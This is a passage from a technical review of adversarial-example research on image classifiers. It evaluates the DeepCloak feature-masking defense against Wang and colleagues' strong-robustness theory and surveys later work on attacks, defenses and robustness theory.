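DeepCloak's partial gain from removing a few features doesn't fit easily with the theory behind it. Under Corollary 5.1, a classifier with one unnecessary feature is as far from strong-robustness as a classifier with a hundred, so removing some of them should achieve nothing until the last one is gone. The gain fits better with the view that a feature matters in proportion to how far an attacker can move it and how much weight the classifier gives it.

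### Which part of the network the mask changes

Wang and colleagues concluded that a continuous classifier's strong-robustness depends on its feature extractor, g1, and not on its decision function, c1. DeepCloak is awkward for this conclusion. The last layer of the network computes a score for each class k by multiplying each feature hⱼ by a weight and adding up the results. With mask values mⱼ, the score becomes:

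sₖ = Σⱼ wₖⱼ · (mⱼ · hⱼ) + bₖ = Σⱼ (wₖⱼ · mⱼ) · hⱼ + bₖ

Setting a feature to zero has the same effect on every input as keeping the feature and setting all of its last-layer weights to zero. Described the second way, the network extracts the same features as before, and only its decision function changes. According to the theory, this change should not affect strong-robustness.

DeepCloak's mask can reasonably be counted as part of g1, the feature extractor in Wang and colleagues' definitions, because it selects features before the classification layer. On that reading, DeepCloak improves the feature extractor, as the theory recommends.

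The reply makes the wording defensible but reveals a problem with the theory. A programmer could delete the mask layer and set the corresponding weights in the last layer to zero, and the network would give the same answer for every image. If this change alters what the theory implies about the network, then the theory isn't describing the network's behavior, which is all that matters to an attacker.

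### Testing against a single attack

Gao and colleagues evaluated DeepCloak only with FGSM, the attack they had also used to choose the features to mask. It is unclear whether they attacked each masked network or reused one set of images made by attacking the original network. They write that they generated attacked images for the whole test set and tested them "on each DNN model", which could mean either. The instructions they published with their code explain how to choose a network, a layer and an attack power, but don't make clear which network they attacked.

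Attacks made against the original network exploit features that the mask removes, so they should be less effective even if the masked network is just as easy to fool in other ways. If the attacks were reused, the 42.34% measures how well old attacks carry over to the masked network. An attacker who knew about the mask would compute the gradient of the masked network instead, which takes no more work than before.

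Even with fresh attacks, FGSM is a weak test because it computes the gradient once and takes a single large step, although the gradient may change along the way. Wang and colleagues' measurements hint at this weakness. On their ImageNet network, FGSM left 39.43% of images correctly classified at power 5 and 38.53% at power 10, so doubling the power lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 10 can make every change allowed at 5 and many more, so a better method would probably have lowered accuracy by much more.

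Iterative attacks are the usual remedy. Projected gradient descent (PGD), for example, takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and pulling the image back whenever the total change exceeds the allowed limit.

In *Adversarial Examples*, a survey of attacks and defenses, Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) judged DeepCloak easy to implement but its improvement in robustness "not substantial", and noted that it sacrifices some accuracy. Their judgment of its robustness has some support, since even with the best mask the network misclassified more than half of the attacked images. They also list DeepCloak as defeated in their catalog of defenses, but their entry names no attack that defeated it. The label deserves little weight because they apply it to most of the defenses in the catalog, including an adversarial training method by Madry and colleagues that other researchers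 had tried and failed to discredit.

### How similar defenses fared

Those researchers specialized in adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defense they face. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR conference whose inventors claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients, which make the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples but don't remove them. They broke six of these seven defenses completely and the other partly.

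They found three ways in which this happens, and devised a countermeasure for each:

- Some defenses include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values. The attacker runs the defense as normal, but computes the gradient as if that step left its input unchanged.
- Some defenses add randomness, so that a single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
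- Some defenses run so many computations in a row that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables to avoid the long chain.

One of the broken defenses, stochastic activation pruning, closely resembles DeepCloak. Serban and colleagues describe it as switching off a random selection of a trained network's internal signals, mostly weak ones, and strengthening the rest to compensate. Like DeepCloak, it needs no retraining. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with pixel changes of at most 0.031 on the scale from 0 to 1, an attack power of about 8.

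This doesn't prove that DeepCloak would also fall to 0%. Its mask is fixed, and multiplying a feature by 0 or 1 leaves a usable gradient, so DeepCloak does not depend on obfuscated gradients. That also makes it easier to attack, because a network with DeepCloak is an ordinary network with some weights set to zero, and an attacker can use PGD on it without any special technique.

Qi's group pursued a related idea in feature squeezing, a defense from 2017. Wang and colleagues had suggested that grouping similar feature values could erase an attacker's changes to unnecessary features. Feature squeezing does this to the image itself, by reducing the number of color levels or by blurring. With 8 brightness levels instead of 256, each level covers 32 of the old values, so a change of 5 usually disappears. The defense then compares the network's predictions for the original and squeezed images,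 and treats a large difference as a sign of an attack.

Serban and colleagues thought that these techniques, which need little computation, deserved further study, but they listed feature squeezing among the defeated defenses and reported that iterative attacks can get past most such detectors. A separate ICLR 2018 defense by Guo and colleagues also processed images before classifying them, using methods that included reducing color depth. Athalye and colleagues cut its ImageNet accuracy to 0%.

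The two defenses that did not obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Madry and colleagues' version generates a new PGD attack on each training image during training and trains the network to classify the attacked images correctly. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an attack power of about 8, and Athalye and colleagues could not find an attack that invalidated the claims made for it. The 47% held up against iterative attacks, which are stronger than the single FGSM step used to measure DeepCloak's 42.34% at power 10. However, the method requires the computationally intensive retraining that DeepCloak was meant to avoid. Athalye and colleagues also noted that it was hard to apply to a dataset as large as ImageNet, and that training only on L∞ attacks gave limited protection against attacks measured in other norms.

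## How the claims compare with later robustness theory

After 2017, other researchers developed theories of adversarial examples, and several of their ideas resemble those of Wang and colleagues, but the resemblance doesn't show influence. Six closely related papers published between 2018 and 2026 do not cite the framework, including one from the University of Virginia, where the framework was developed.

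### Which label the classifier has to match

The Virginia paper bears on the claim that a definition of adversarial examples must include an oracle. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted existing definitions by what they compare the classifier's answer on the altered input with:

- **Prediction change:** the classifier's own answer on the original input.
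- **Corrupted instance:** the true label of the original input.
- **Error region:** the true label of the altered input.

An attack succeeds if the two differ. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) proposed a stricter definition based on a reference classifier, such as human vision. Under this definition, an attack succeeds only if the classifier agrees with the reference on the original input but disagrees with it on the altered one, and the reference gives both inputs the same label.

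Suppose an attacker alters a handwritten 3 within the permitted limits. The table shows under which definitions the altered image is a successful attack. The entry for Definition 2.2 assumes that the original and altered images are close under the oracle's metric.

| Classifier's answers | True labels | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region | Suggala and colleagues | Definition 2.2 |
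|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, then 8 | 3, then 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3, then 8 | 3, then 8 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3, then 3 | 3, then 8 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| 8, then 3 | 3, then 3 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

Diochnos and colleagues point out that even a perfect classifier could look fragile under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. When the attacker turns the 3 into a real 8, a classifier that labels both images correctly still fails under these two definitions. Their three definitions coincide if the classifier is right about every original input and small changes never alter the true label, because only the top row of the table is then possible.

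When those conditions fail, the definitions can give very different results. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that answer "yes" when every bit on a list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists 5 bits and the learned rule lists those 5 plus 95 others. On random inputs the learned rule almost always answers "no", which is right about 97% of the time. By their formula for prediction change, an attacker must flip about 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's answer. But the attacker can cause a mistake with about 2.5 flips on average by setting the 5 relevant bits to 1, which makes the true answer "yes" while the learned rule still answers "no".

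Diochnos and colleagues recommended the error-region definition because it is the only one of the three that guarantees a wrong answer on the altered input. Their results support Wang and colleagues' claim that true labels are needed. Suggala and colleagues came closer to Definition 2.2 and fixed one of its flaws by not counting a change that corrects a mistake.

Neither paper adopted the other half of Definition 2.2, which measures distance in the oracle's feature space. Suggala and colleagues limit the perturbation with an ordinary norm, and Diochnos and colleagues count changed bits. These distances are easy to compute, but they would still exclude an attack like the malicious PDF padded with 67 extra pages. According to *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022), researchers still had no universally agreed definition of adversarial risk, the error rate of a classifier under attack.

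### Unnecessary features that predict the label

Corollary 5.1 concerns a single unnecessary feature, which may barely help an attacker if its weight is tiny, but a million such features together can be enough to change nearly every prediction. Suggala and colleagues proved that a linear classifier with small weights on many irrelevant features can have an error rate within 2 percentage points of the best possible, even though an attacker can fool it on at least 95% of inputs.

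For example, suppose the relevant features give a score that averages 9 in favor of the right class, with a standard deviation of 3. A classifier that uses only these features is wrong about 0.13% of the time. Adding a million irrelevant features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 0.001, raises the error rate only to about 0.22%. But an attacker can then shift each irrelevant feature by 0.018 in the harmful direction. This moves the score by 0.001 × 1,000,000 × 0.018 = 18, which flips more than 99% of the classifier's answers but doesn't affect an oracle that ignores those features.

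A classifier can acquire weights on irrelevant inputs by accident. Suggala and colleagues also analyzed data in which the irrelevant inputs never vary. Training then leaves the weights on those inputs at their random initial values, which an attacker can exploit.

In both cases the extra features carry no information. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that real networks are vulnerable because they rely on features that *do* predict the label. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and non-robust if a permitted perturbation can remove or reverse that correlation.

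To test this, they picked a target class for each training image, used PGD to alter the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabeled it with that class. To a person, the new labels looked wrong. They then trained new networks on the relabeled images and tested those networks on the original test images with the correct labels. Restricted ImageNet, shown in the table, groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones.

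| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, the targets are fixed, so every dog might be labeled "frog". A network that learned from visible shapes would then call dogs frogs and fail the test. The networks still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, so they must have learned something from the perturbations that also helps to classify ordinary images.

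This result fills a gap in the framework, which does not explain why a classifier would learn an unnecessary feature. Ilyas and colleagues argue that it does so because training rewards accuracy and the feature improves it. They also tested an idea that Wang and colleagues had only suggested, that attacks transfer between networks because the networks learn similar features. Among five network designs, those that learned most from the relabeled images were also fooled most often by attacks made against the original network.

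Ilyas and colleagues also produced a close mathematical counterpart to the framework's comparison of two distances. They considered two classes of data with the same bell-shaped spread around different averages. The learned features define one distance between inputs, and the attacker's limit defines another. They proved that the attack raises the loss by

tr[ (I + (C·Σ − I)⁻¹)² ] − d

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes the data's spread in each direction, C sets how heavily the attacker is penalized for distance, d is the number of dimensions, I is the identity matrix, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a fixed total spread, the increase is smallest when the data spread equally in all directions, which makes the two distances agree up to scale. With two dimensions and C = 2, spreads of 1 in both directions give an increase of 6, while spreads of 1.4 and 0.6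 give about 36. Unlike condition 4.6, this formula measures the harm caused by a mismatch between the two distances.

### The dispute over non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every adversarial example exploits a useful feature. They cited Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a network could not learn to classify ordinary images.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised a broader challenge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, arguing that a truly useful feature should help with more than one way of learning. They built versions of CIFAR-10 that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then trained networks on them with four methods, one that used labels in the ordinary way and three that learned from images without labels. For each method, they divided the accuracy reached with each kind of feature by the accuracy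 reached with ordinary images. The lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. They concluded that non-robust features are more like shortcuts that work for one training method.

This qualifies the word "useful" but doesn't overturn the result of the experiment with relabeled images. Wang and colleagues studied only classifiers that learned from labels, for which a shortcut that raises accuracy is worth learning.

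Li and colleagues' other finding is more of a problem for the framework. Ilyas and colleagues had rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images kept 21.85% accuracy under an attack that reduced a normally trained network to 0%. Li and colleagues also trained networks on rebuilt images, but tested them with AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks, allowing L∞ changes of up to 4/255. Ordinary training with labels gave 12.37% accuracy, and one of the label-free methods gave only 0.23%. If better features were all that mattered, the rebuilt images should have helped much more. However, the rebuilding is imperfect, so some non-robust features may have remained.

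Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, proposed that adversarial examples result from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Suppose one feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each. An attacker who activates each of those 50 by only 0.2 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 to the target feature, as if it were present.

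They tested this in small networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For an 18-layer image network, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, so the evidence that superposition *causes* vulnerability comes only from the small networks. They measured superposition in the image network indirectly, using sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's internal signals into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the signals of robust networks more accurately, which suggests less overlap. Images altered by PGD activated 2.8 times as many of these features in the last stage as clean images did.

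If superposition makes classifiers easier to fool, a classifier could use exactly the oracle's features and still be vulnerable because it packs them too tightly. Under Qi's framework, such a classifier is strong-robust. Superposition would also limit DeepCloak, since each signal it switches off may carry parts of several features, including ones the classifier needs.

Gorton and Lewis also suggest their own explanation for the experiment with relabeled images, which is that a network can learn from the perturbations because they contain overlapping pieces of useful features. Both accounts predict that training on those images works, so its success isn't evidence for one over the other.

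### Counting the dimensions of a concept

A March 2026 paper compares networks and people by counting dimensions. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, considered all the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they started from random noise and adjusted it step by step until the network was confident enough. They then measured how many dimensions the samples occupied, mainly with the participation ratio:

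(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. If three directions have variations of 1, 1 and 0, the ratio is 4/2 = 2. If the variations are 10, 0.1 and 0.1, the ratio is about 1.04, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, each class occupied about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while the real photographs in a class occupied about 10. On ImageNet, each class occupied over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions for a standard network, while the photographs occupied about 20. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

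They also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found a clear negative correlation between dimension and accuracy under attack. They plot this correlation but don't give a coefficient. The most robust networks still had a dimension of about 250. One of them had 71.07% accuracy under attack. Its lowest-dimensional classes, with 80 to 140 dimensions, produced some samples that people could recognize as deer, dogs or horses. In most other cases the samples looked like noise.

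Some researchers argue that networks are vulnerable because the set of images they classify confidently has a high dimension, and a set that fills nearly all of image space is close to every image. The correlation between high dimension and low robustness is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Each sample from the set starts as noise that varies in all 3,072 dimensions and is adjusted until the network is confident. If the network is easy to fool, a slight adjustment is enough, so the samples keep almost all of that variation. High dimension and low robustness may therefore both reflect how little an image has to change to fool the network.

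The human side of the comparison is also uncertain, because Salvatore and colleagues measured photographs rather than people's judgments. People would still recognize a cat after a faint change to any pixel, so the set of images they would call cats extends at least slightly in every dimension. That set also includes drawings and other pictures not in CIFAR-10.

The paper is the closest recent counterpart to the claim that classifiers use more dimensions than the oracle, but it counts the dimensions of the set of inputs assigned to a class, not the features the classifier uses. A rule that answers "yes" whenever x1 is positive ignores x2, so its "yes" inputs spread across two dimensions. A rule that also requires x2 to equal x1 uses both features, and its "yes" inputs lie along a line. Using more features can therefore give a class fewer dimensions. When a network confidently labels noise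 as a cat, it is probably failing to check for something that people look for, as well as using features that people don't.

### When only the true label changes

Wang and colleagues concluded that a classifier that uses only some of the oracle's features, and no others, is strong-robust, though inaccurate. Later researchers treated insensitivity to the oracle's remaining features as a weakness that attackers can exploit. In 2018 Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues completely changed the visible content of images without changing a network's output. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues made small changes to handwritten digits that altered the digit people saw, but did not alter the outputs of networks built to resist changes of that size.

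Definition 2.2 excludes adversarial examples in which the oracle's label changes but the classifier's output doesn't. Suppose the oracle's label is "yes" only when x1 and x2 are both positive, and a classifier uses only x1. Moving an input from (1, 0.1) to (1, −0.1) changes the oracle's label to "no", but the classifier still outputs "yes". The framework calls this classifier strong-robust, while under the error-region definition the attack succeeds. The classifier therefore counts as robust partly because of how Wang and colleagues defined an attack.

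How often this matters depends on the size of the perturbation. Suggala and colleagues cite a user study by Sharif and colleagues suggesting that L∞ changes larger than 0.1 can alter the true labels of CIFAR-10 images. That is about three times the usual test limit of 8/255. Suggala and colleagues considered it unclear whether the usual limits are small enough to rule out such label changes.

Sravanti Addepalli and colleagues addressed larger perturbations in 2022. They distinguished changes that alter an oracle's prediction, which they called oracle-sensitive, from changes that don't. A network should keep its prediction only when the oracle's stays the same, so they designed a form of adversarial training to align the two. Their approach is similar to Definition 2.2, but it handles oracle-sensitive changes in training instead of excluding them.

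### Accuracy and robustness together

In the framework, a classifier with exactly the oracle's features can be both accurate and robust. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that accuracy and robustness can conflict. In their example, one strong feature matches the label with probability p, and an attacker can't reverse it. Many weak features each lean slightly toward the right label, and together they predict it almost perfectly. An attacker can shift every weak feature by twice its average lean, so that each leans toward the wrong label instead. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with accuracy of at least 1 − δ on clean inputs then has accuracy of at most δ × p/(1 − p) under attack. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack, while one that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

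The example doesn't refute the framework, because no oracle that meets Wang and colleagues' definition fits the example. They define an oracle as a noise-free source of true labels, but an oracle that uses only the strong feature gives the wrong label 5% of the time. An oracle that also uses the weak features would usually change its label after the attack, so the attack would not satisfy Definition 2.2. Diochnos and colleagues likewise note that the conflict arises under the corrupted-instance definition.

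Suggala and colleagues found conditions under which accuracy and robustness do not conflict. Under their definition of robustness, if the reference classifier is as accurate as possible, then so is a classifier that minimizes ordinary errors and errors under attack together. Under the usual definition, the same holds if no perturbation within the attacker's limit changes the most accurate classifier's answer. In a simulation where no classifier could have an error rate below 30%, training against attacks left the error at 30% until the perturbation limit exceeded the distance from the classes to their boundary. With larger limits, the error could rise.

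These theorems assume unlimited data and an unrestricted choice of classifier. In practice, making a classifier more robust has lowered its accuracy on clean inputs. In Ilyas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 70.90% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.25% to 90.83%. They also describe a simple problem in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Only adversarial training finds it, because ordinary training settles on an accurate classifier that is easy to fool.
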